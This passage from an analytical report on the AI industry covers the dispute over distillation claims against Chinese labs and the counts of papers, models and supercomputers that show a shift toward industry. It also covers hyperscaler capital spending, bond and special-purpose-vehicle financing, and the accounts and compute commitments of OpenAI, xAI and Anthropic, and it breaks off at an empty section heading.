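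China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the same month. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report for the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote a ministry spokesperson describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power. An American official told Reuters that in earlier talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against outright theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments.

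Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. It is harder to settle how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

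The advisory is weak evidence that DeepSeek's original V3 and R1 learned from American models. It lists 12 American models as sources for V3 and R1, but most came out after the original V3, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two also came out after the alleged campaign for V3 and R1 ended in mid-2025. The original V3 could have learned from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and later versions of V3 and R1 may have used data from the listed models.

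Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of the text used to pretrain V3, so distillation cannot have replaced most of the pretraining. A small set of excellent examples can still make a big difference in the later stages of training, where models learn to reason, write software and act as agents. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, the ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, which would add little to DeepSeek's costs. The large cost missing from DeepSeek's figures is the American laboratories' spending on the teacher models.

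The case that training on data from a leading lab's model has a large effect is stronger for newer models. The NSA, CISA and the FBI allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing Kimi K3 in August, so if the allegation is right, Moonshot used data from Fable 5 within weeks of its release. Nobody outside Moonshot can compare K3 with a version trained without that data, so it remains unproven that the data is the main reason K3 came close to the frontier.

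### Start-ups funded on reputation

Two American start-ups raised billions of dollars mainly on their founders' ideas and records. One was Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024 and which raised $1 billion within three months. According to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), SSI had raised $7 billion by July 2026, and about 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn. The company had no product or revenue, but had raised more than $200 million for each of those people.

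SSI spent its first two years on research and published none of it. Then Nvidia made what SSI called a "substantial" investment, reportedly $5 billion, to give SSI ten times the compute within 12 months. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first release might be near, but this reflected investors' expectations, and outsiders had no model to test.

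Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati and unrelated to the 1980s supercomputer maker, raised $2 billion in 2025 and has released models. In September 2026 it was in talks to raise $5–6 billion, about half from Nvidia, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put the valuation at $40 billion or more. The company was still preparing the round in November, when Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, reported that a third of its team had left, some for Meta. That month it announced Inkling 2 Small, a model for customers to train further on their own data, and promised to release its weights a week later, according to 孙 (2026), in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*.

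Researchers can still raise money on their ideas, or at least on a reputation for having had good ones. In 2013 Google paid $44 million for Sutskever and his two colleagues and supplied the computers itself. SSI's founders needed over 20 times that sum in their first funding round alone. Sutskever may be right that small experiments can prove an idea, but SSI now wants a much bigger computer to test its research at scale, and that requires far more money than the first round.

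Neither company has shown that a small budget is enough to lead. SSI's $7 billion is an enormous sum, but it is modest by the leaders' standards, only slightly more than Anthropic spent on R&D compute in the first half of 2026. The founders also built their reputations at some of the richest laboratories, so these cases are a poor guide to what an unknown researcher with an equally good idea could raise. Nvidia gains from selling chips to the companies it funds, so its investments are not an impartial judgment of their ideas.

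### What a few months are worth

Waiting makes a model cheaper to train, but a lag of a few months is too short for general progress to account for the followers' savings. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and chips deliver 38% more computing per dollar each year, waiting 93 days cuts the cost of a final training run by about 40%, and waiting six or seven months cuts it by about two-thirds. Yet OpenAI spent roughly 25 times as much on R&D compute as Z.ai in the first half of 2025, assuming OpenAI's projected spending was spread evenly across the year.

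Even if Z.ai has narrowed that difference since then, it must have saved money in other ways. It can skip research whose results are already public, distil the leaders' models and work on fewer products. The first two are possible only because other companies did the work first. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer think the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. The current lag is consistent with a follower that relies mainly on copying, which would catch up and then stall, or with one that has strong research of its own and could take the lead.

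The lag also affects whether it is profitable to lead. At $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in about $17 billion in 93 days. Not all of that depends on being ahead, since customers also pay for reliability and for products they already know. But if open-weight models offer nearly the same ability soon afterwards at a fraction of the price, the leaders have less time to earn back their research costs. Cloutier and colleagues report that investors fear this. Low-cost competition could make frontier research harder to fund from sales without reducing its cost.

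## Counts of who writes the papers, trains the models and owns the machines

To see where most of the work happens, researchers have counted AI papers, models and supercomputers across the field and sorted them by the kind of organisation behind them. Individual cases such as DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence are too few to establish this.

### Papers at the leading conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) uses 171,394 papers from 57 leading conferences held between 2000 and 2019 to study who gained after AlexNet's success in 2012 made graphics chips a standard tool of AI research. Ten of the conferences covered AI, and the other 47 areas such as software engineering and mobile computing.

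Comparing AI papers before and after 2012 would confuse the effect of the breakthrough with the general growth of computer science. Ahmed and Wahed instead estimated how many papers each group would have published if the breakthrough had not happened, using a method called generalised synthetic control. A statistical model learns from the 47 other conferences which trends run through computer science as a whole, and from each AI conference's record before 2012 how closely it follows them. It then projects that conference forward:

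expected papers = conference's usual level + general change that year + (conference's sensitivity × shared trends) + effect of the conference's size

The table shows the effect of the breakthrough in papers per conference per year. The effect is the actual number of papers minus the expected number, averaged over the AI conferences and the years from 2012 onward. The first results column counts a paper once for every group with at least one author on it, and the second divides credit for each paper among its authors and their employers.

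| Group | Any author counts | Credit divided |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear effect | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear effect | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

The companies' gain was small until about 2014 and reached around 180 papers per conference in 2019. It overlaps with the top universities' gain because the two groups often wrote papers together. Papers that companies wrote with universities rose by about 41 per conference, while papers they wrote alone rose by eight. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for joint papers, every group of universities outside the top 50 lost ground.

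Two checks support the result. Ahmed and Wahed find no effect when they treat 2009 as the year of the breakthrough, or when they treat software engineering as the field that changed. But they acknowledge that the later estimates may be too high. If companies moved researchers into AI from other areas, that shift would have taken papers away from the comparison conferences as well as adding them to the AI conferences.

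Companies also had better equipment. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the hardware in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Teams with an author from industry reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams', and around 30% of them had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. These figures measure the hardware's theoretical top speed and don't account for how long it ran, so the difference in compute could be larger or smaller than fivefold.

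More recent counts of papers seem to contradict the idea that companies took over. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), attributes 68.1% of AI papers in 2024 to universities, 12.4% to government institutions and 11.5% to companies, excluding papers whose authors' employers are unknown. Among the 100 most-cited papers of each year, the number from companies fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025), a study of some 9,000 papers with accompanying code, also found that purely academic teams dominate the literature, although teams that mix academic and company researchers have more success with both their papers and their code.

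The leading laboratories have become more secretive since 2022, and a method that a company keeps to itself adds nothing to the count of papers. The fall in company papers since then is therefore poor evidence that companies stopped investing heavily in research, and the counts don't show that universities lead AI. The growth in company papers up to 2019 is still good evidence that companies were investing heavily in research at the time.

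### Notable models

Counts of models are a more direct measure of who builds frontier AI. Stanford HAI reports 95 notable models for 2025. Companies alone produced 87 of them (91.6%), universities and companies together produced five, universities alone produced one, and other organisations produced two. The previous edition of its report put the companies' share for 2024 at about 90%.

Epoch AI staff choose the notable models by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or attracting many citations. The list therefore does not include every model, and past totals change as Epoch AI adds older ones.

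In an earlier version of the list, models could also qualify through wide use. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that this favours companies, which can release a model to millions of customers. They removed the models that had qualified only through wide use and examined the quarter of the remaining models with the most training compute for their time. Universities produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s but about 10% in the early 2020s, and teams entirely from industry produced around 81% in 2022. The choice of criteria therefore doesn't explain the companies' dominance.

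Universities trained models with far less compute than companies did. ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences, was the largest model that an academic team had trained on unlabelled data. The team used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, but the training took less than 1% of the compute used for the largest industrial model.

A count of models gives each one the same weight, so it measures activity better than capability. OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven, although Anthropic's models are among the most capable. The University of Illinois contributed to three, as many as Meta. Since all the developers near the top of the capability rankings are companies, the private share of frontier models is probably higher than 91.6%.

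The United States produced 50 of the 2025 models, China 30 and South Korea five. Most of China's leading models that year came from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The move into industry had earlier seemed less complete in China. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations had trained a substantial share of the large models developed outside industry, and that state-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence gave researchers exceptional amounts of money and compute.

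### AI supercomputers

Nobody keeps a complete register of the machines that train AI. The best-known public ranking of supercomputers, the Top500, relies on owners to submit their machines, and many companies don't. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues built a dataset from company announcements, the Top500, Epoch AI's list of models and web searches. They included any machine on a single campus that had chips suited to AI training and, when it opened, was at least 1% as fast as the fastest such machine. This gave them 501 machines from 2019 to early 2025, plus 225 older ones.

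The speed of the ten leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both rose about 1.6-fold a year. Hardware costs rose 1.9-fold a year. Summit, the American government machine that led in 2019, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, while xAI's Colossus, the leader in March 2025, cost an estimated $7 billion. If the trend continued, the hardware of the leading machine in mid-2030 would cost $200 billion. Pilz and colleagues expect nine in ten of their cost figures to be within a factor of three of the true cost.

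Ownership changed just as quickly. Companies held less than 40% of the dataset's total computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest is in machines that companies own jointly with governments or universities, and in company projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government.

Governments kept buying machines, but the leading public machines became 1.9 times as fast each year, while the leading company machines became 2.7 times as fast. Over six years, these rates give increases of 47-fold and almost 390-fold. Much of the public growth probably came from better chips rather than larger purchases, since each new generation of chips was much faster than the last. As of March 2025, the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had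 22% of the speed of Colossus.

The public share of the hardware was 60% in 2019, but there is little sign that governments and universities were leading in its use for AI before they lost that majority. Summit and Sierra, the American government's leading machines at the time, had chips that could train AI, but the government had built them for many kinds of science. Companies were already responsible for some of the largest training runs, such as the one for AlphaGo Zero.

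### Machines missing from the count

Pilz and colleagues estimate from chip production that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Governments usually publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share is probably higher than the recorded 80%. For example, if the dataset included half of all public capacity and a tenth of all private capacity, the recorded private-to-public ratio of 80 to 15 would mean a true ratio of 800 to 30, and companies would own about 96%.

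Secret government machines would push the share the other way, and no search of public documents will find them, but chip sales limit how large they can be. Analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains as a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an Nvidia H100. Stanford HAI reports Epoch AI's estimate that the major chip designers had supplied 17.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Owning half of that would take about 8.5 million, or some $340 billion at the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier. Newer chips offer more speed for the money, but even at half the price the total would be $170 billion. Intelligence agencies may well have large uncounted machines, but it is hard to see how they could have hidden purchases on that scale.

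The figures for countries are less certain. The United States hosted about 75% of the dataset's capacity in March 2025, and China hosted about 15%. China's recorded share was about 40% at the start of 2022, and Pilz and colleagues can't tell whether it really fell that far or whether their searches missed too many machines.

### The newest data on the largest sites

Company sites have kept growing since the supercomputer study ended. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened in 2024. xAI, Microsoft and Meta sites have held the record, as has one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

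Huawei's data center near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its capital cost at $6.4 billion. Epoch AI used satellite images of the cooling equipment, company statements and reports about which chips Huawei had available. In November 2026, its related analysis *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* put the site at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. SpaceX, which xAI joined in February 2026, owns Colossus 2.

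Horinger's capacity rose from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, also doubling about every seven months. But Epoch AI expects only 141,000 by early 2028, so the site would fall further behind if the record kept growing at its recent pace. Money isn't the only obstacle. Horinger's total capital cost was about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, while the hardware alone for Colossus cost $35,000 per chip in early 2025. Part of the gap comes from what each figure covers, but it also fits with Huawei's chips being less advanced.

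The 7% figure compares two sites, and many smaller sites could give China a much larger share of the world's total. It also compares two companies, so neither Horinger nor Colossus 2 shows a state outspending private business.

### Owners and users

A company can own a machine without using it. Epoch AI lists SpaceX as the owner of the original Colossus and Anthropic as its user, so a count by owner would assign a rival's compute to SpaceX. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separately estimates the compute used by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division, and notes that some developers mainly rent compute from other companies.

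The counts of models confirm that owners and developers are partly different groups. Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest owners of data centres, yet neither had more than one notable model in 2025. OpenAI had the most notable models and has rented much of its compute, while Google both develops models and owns data centres. When a developer rents compute, it needs enough money for the rent, and the owner needs enough to build the data centre.

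Public researchers can also rent machines, so the 15% public share of machines doesn't measure how much AI work universities and governments do. A machine's location also doesn't show which country benefits from it. ChinaTalk argues that the American government cannot know how China uses American compute unless it requires cloud companies to identify their customers.

Ownership is also a poor guide to who ultimately pays. Anthropic's rent helps SpaceX recover the cost of Colossus, and Anthropic gets that money from its customers and investors.

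### Did compute cause the move to industry?

Industry's share of large models and machines rose as training became more expensive. Higher pay, private data and profitable products could also have drawn the work into companies. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, list data, compute and engineering talent as the reasons AI research shifted toward industry.

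Ahmed and Wahed argue that compute played a major part. They compared the number of papers from each group with OpenAI's yearly estimates of the compute behind leading models. After 2012, companies published more as compute rose, the top 50 universities gained much less, and lower-ranked universities lost. But the compute figure is the same for every conference in a given year, so anything else that rose over the same years, such as salaries or revenue from AI products, would give a similar result.

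They also compared the words in the papers' summaries. Large companies wrote more about deep learning and graphics chips, while universities ranked 301–500 wrote more about older methods and the cost of computation. This pattern fits a shortage of chips. A shortage of people trained in deep learning could also explain the choice of methods, but it would less easily explain the concern about cost.

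Besiroglu and colleagues compared 25 areas of machine learning, covering about 1.2 million publications. From 2012 to 2021, a 10% rise in compute-related words in an area was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers from purely academic teams. In research on language models, the fall was 2.76%. Comparing areas is better than comparing years, because a general rise in salaries should affect every area. However, companies had the most to gain from language technology. They also use compute-related words more often, so an influx of companies for any reason would raise the word count.

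Ahmed and Wahed found that large companies outside the technology industry published no more AI papers than expected after 2012. This counts against explaining AI research by money and chips alone, since many of these companies could have bought as many graphics cards as a software company. They mainly lacked products that better AI would quickly improve, and researchers who knew how to build it.

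Google's purchases of DNNresearch and DeepMind suggest that talent mattered before training became expensive. Ahmed and Wahed cite research showing that large companies hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Houssard cites a finding that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Yet pay and compute are hard to separate as motives, because researchers also move to get access to chips.

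Private data is probably a weaker explanation for the first part of the shift. Academics had assembled the dataset used to train AlexNet, and early language models relied heavily on text from the public web. Data from users may matter more now that companies train models on specialised tasks.

Some academics also chose to leave the most expensive research. Besiroglu and colleagues note that universities study a wider range of questions, and that a small improvement to a well-explored method may be worth a lot to a company but offer little scientific insight. A falling academic share of large models therefore doesn't measure how many academics wanted to train one and couldn't.

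A better test would be to give universities far more compute and see what they built. Public computers for researchers begin to do this, but they are much smaller than the leading companies' sites. The Swiss model Apertus was disappointing, and although it is only one result, it suggests that universities would need experienced staff as well as chips to return to the frontier.

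## How cloud companies and AI laboratories raise the money, from their accounts

TrendForce, a market research firm, expects the nine cloud companies that own most AI machines to spend $957 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. That is nearly four times the cost of the whole Apollo programme in today's money. TrendForce expects them to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The nine are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China.

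### What the company accounts confirm

TrendForce describes its 2026 figure as a 106% rise, which puts 2025 spending at about $465 billion. The companies' accounts support that. In 2025 Amazon spent about $131 billion, Google's parent Alphabet $91 billion, Microsoft $83 billion in cash and Meta $72 billion. Oracle's roughly $35 billion brings the total to about $412 billion. That leaves about $53 billion for the four Chinese companies, which is plausible. Microsoft's headline figure was about $35 billion higher because it also counts equipment obtained through long leases.

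The 2026 figure is still a forecast. Early in the year, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors they expected to spend a combined $490–520 billion, about 70% more than in 2025. TrendForce forecasts a doubling, so it assumes that the companies will spend well beyond their first plans.

Only part of this money goes into AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and every cloud company buys ordinary servers for websites and databases. Meta uses many of the same chips to train models and to choose posts and advertisements. The companies don't report AI spending separately using a common definition. Alphabet has said that about 60% of its capital spending goes on servers and the rest on data centres and networks, but this doesn't show which servers run AI.

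Spending on frontier models is smaller still. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic spent about $19 billion in the first nine months. Their combined spending for the year is probably less than a tenth of TrendForce's $957 billion total. The comparison is imperfect because a company pays for a data centre upfront and then rents it out for years. Even so, most of the total funds capacity for the hyperscalers' own products, other cloud customers and expected future demand.

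### Cash, bonds and hidden debt

Until recently the largest hyperscalers could pay for their capital spending from their existing businesses. In 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together generated roughly $580 billion in operating cash and spent about $380 billion of it, or 65%, on capital investment. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a forecast by Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research that the four will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. On those figures, operating cash would cover two-thirds of the spending, and the rest would have to come from other sources.

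The gap could be larger. The same four companies accounted for about 81% of the nine companies' spending in 2025. If they kept that share, they would spend $2 trillion over 2026 and 2027 alone, based on TrendForce's forecasts.

Bonds are the most visible way to fill the funding gap, because the debt appears on the companies' balance sheets. In the autumn of 2025, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds, Alphabet about $25 billion, Oracle $18 billion and Amazon $15 billion. A long lease serves much the same purpose less visibly, because the landlord borrows the money and the company agrees to pay rent for years.

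A company can keep even more debt off its own accounts by using a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own one project and borrow against it. In October 2025 Meta formed one with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build Hyperion, a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The vehicle raised most of the money from bond investors. Meta will rent the data centre from the vehicle and does not count the vehicle's debt as its own. Meta can leave after four years, but it has guaranteed the investors a minimum value for the site, so leaving could cost it billions.

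The credit-rating agency S&P finds that such arrangements are becoming more common and make hyperscalers harder to assess (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). S&P expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX all to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, meaning that each will spend more on capital than it takes in from operations. It does not expect a recovery before 2029.

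In October, Mark Habib of S&P described hyperscalers in effect guaranteeing large data-centre projects or backing smaller AI companies, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). He said some of these obligations may appear neither in company disclosures nor in the deals S&P rates. S&P has no estimate of the amount, so nobody outside the companies can reliably say how much of the 2026 money comes from cash, bonds, leases and special-purpose vehicles.

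Habib saw no reason to change the companies' ratings then. But S&P's forecast of a recovery assumes that revenue growth will speed up in 2028 just as growth in capital spending slows. S&P expects the six companies to spend over $7 trillion on data centres and AI from 2025 to 2030, so if the recovery were delayed by even a year or two, they would have to borrow much more.

### OpenAI's route from donations to contracts

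OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, with pledges of $1 billion from Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Amazon's cloud business and others. It later said it had received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, because it said it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The company capped the first investors' profits at 100 times their stake, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion.

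OpenAI's later rounds were much larger. It raised $6.6 billion in 2024, then announced a $40 billion round in 2025, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. According to the website anintent, which cites TechCrunch, a March 2026 round raised $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion. The three biggest backers were Amazon, which pledged up to $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank, which pledged $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing to OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI had replaced its profit-capped structure with a more ordinary company, in which Microsoft held about 27% and the non-profit about 26%.

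OpenAI's purchases have grown even faster than its funding. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI compute contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Its figures imply about $138 billion more with Amazon. These are the contracts' face values, some of which are upper limits, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much it could cancel.

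OpenAI cannot yet cover its costs from sales. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, gives its revenue as $13.07 billion in what appears to be 2025, against costs of about $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, more than Microsoft had committed by 2023 to invest in OpenAI. OpenAI's net loss was $60.4 billion, but about $40 billion of that came from outside its operations, mostly from changes in the estimated value of securities, and did not use up cash.

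OpenAI's revenue had reached $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026, but its operating loss was about $13.6 billion, 24 times Anthropic's, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The ratio is rough because the two companies' accounting differs. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had not grown for two months. Its contracts equal nearly 15 years of sales at that level.

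### xAI and the SpaceX share sale

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. It raised tens of billions of dollars in shares and debt to build Colossus and train Grok, but had far less revenue than OpenAI. When SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026, xAI gained a parent with income from rocket launches and satellite internet. In June SpaceX sold $75 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.75 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*). Investors who bought those shares for the rocket business also funded xAI.

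SpaceX also rents computers to Anthropic, which has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia-based computing through 2029. The payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, calculates that the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue.

This income may not last, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial terms end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would still own the chips and would have to find another customer or make Grok much more successful.

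### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's first backers were wealthy individuals. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million round in 2021, and most of a $580 million round in 2022 came from Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which later collapsed. Google began investing in early 2023, and Amazon put in $8 billion under agreements made in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private round in May 2026. By then other investors, including sovereign wealth funds, had become far more important.

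Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. EconoTimes reports that the public offering, at $83 a share, raised about $93.5 billion and implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026) gives a lower figure from the day before trading began. The difference of about 15% is consistent with the underwriting banks later using their option to sell extra shares. A private placement with seven suppliers raised another $26 billion, for a total of roughly $119.5 billion. The terms also allowed existing shareholders to sell, so Anthropic may not have received all of the money.

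The prospectus, which a company must publish before such a sale, gives the most detailed public accounts of any independent frontier laboratory. The 2025 figures come from *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), and the 2026 figures come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

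| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | $42 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $80.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $23.3 billion |

Anthropic's net losses mostly reflect the rise in its share price. Amazon had lent it money through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Suppose a note converts into 100 million shares. When a share is worth $20, the company owes its lender shares worth $2 billion. If the share price rises to $60, it owes shares worth $6 billion and must record a $4 billion loss under accounting rules, although no money has left the company. Cape Fear Advisors puts this charge at $94.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about 90% of the net loss.

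The operating loss is a better guide to the business, though it also includes non-cash items. In the third quarter these included $2 billion for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The other main cause of the loss was $5 billion in cash spent on compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under long contracts.

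The improvement in Anthropic's business also showed in its cash flow. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. Capital spending was only $482 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

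### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's capital spending is so low because it rents. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), the leases Anthropic had signed but not yet begun were on other companies' balance sheets, and those companies can borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay.

Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A draft prospectus weeks earlier put the total at $518 billion, so published totals go out of date quickly. These totals also combine very different kinds of commitments. AIStockWire's narrower count is $671.5 billion, of which it classes $441.7 billion as non-cancelable.

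Anthropic's firmest commitments are to three cloud companies. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimum payments at $44.9 billion for Microsoft, $110 billion for Amazon and $121.3 billion for Google. Anthropic owes these sums even if it doesn't use the computers. It can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft never delivers. The contracts end between 2033 and 2036. Spread evenly, the three minimums come to roughly $34 billion a year, or about 42% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of October.

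Herrera and Kahn (2026) explain in *Anthropic’s S-1 makes clear it’s on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. Anthropic is trying to move large customers to fixed multi-year contracts, but in June it had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under such contracts.

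### How circular financing works

In circular financing, a supplier gives a customer money that the customer then spends on the supplier's products. Amazon's relationship with Anthropic works like this:

1. Amazon buys Anthropic's shares or notes. It had invested $18 billion by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).
2. Anthropic commits to spending at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036.
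3. Anthropic trains and runs models on that cloud, and Amazon records the payments as sales.
4. If Anthropic grows, its valuation rises and Amazon records a gain on its investment.
5. The higher sales and the gain help both companies to raise more money, some of which pays for more data centres and chips.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. A supplier invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on computing that costs the supplier $6 billion to provide. The supplier then reports $10 billion in sales, a $4 billion profit and a stake it values at $10 billion. Yet it has $6 billion less cash than before, and no outside customer has paid anything. Whether the stake is worth $10 billion depends on whether outside customers start paying later.

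Amazon's $18 billion could pay for at most 16% of Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon. Another $15 billion, which Amazon has promised conditionally, would raise that limit to 30%. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or other investors. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, calculates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of it a year later. Investors, including Anthropic's suppliers, therefore covered much of the bill in 2025, but revenue from customers now covers it. OpenAI's position still looks much more like Anthropic's in 2025.

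Anthropic's most circular arrangement is with Broadcom, which makes Google's specialised AI chips and leases equipment to Anthropic. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent. Under the contract, Anthropic cannot pay any of that sum in cash. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent grows to $1.56 billion after five years.

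Broadcom must still find cash to produce the chips, and has sought $60 billion in debt to do so. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a related plan from June 2026, in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone would arrange about $36 billion for a special-purpose vehicle to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would protect the lenders holding the safer debt if the chips lost too much value.

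Suppliers have long lent to their customers, and the money's return to the lender doesn't by itself make these deals fraudulent. They are dangerous because several companies' accounts come to depend on the same expected customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Broadcom's financing creates potential conflicts of interest, according to Dina's *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (2026).

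### What the funders get besides shares

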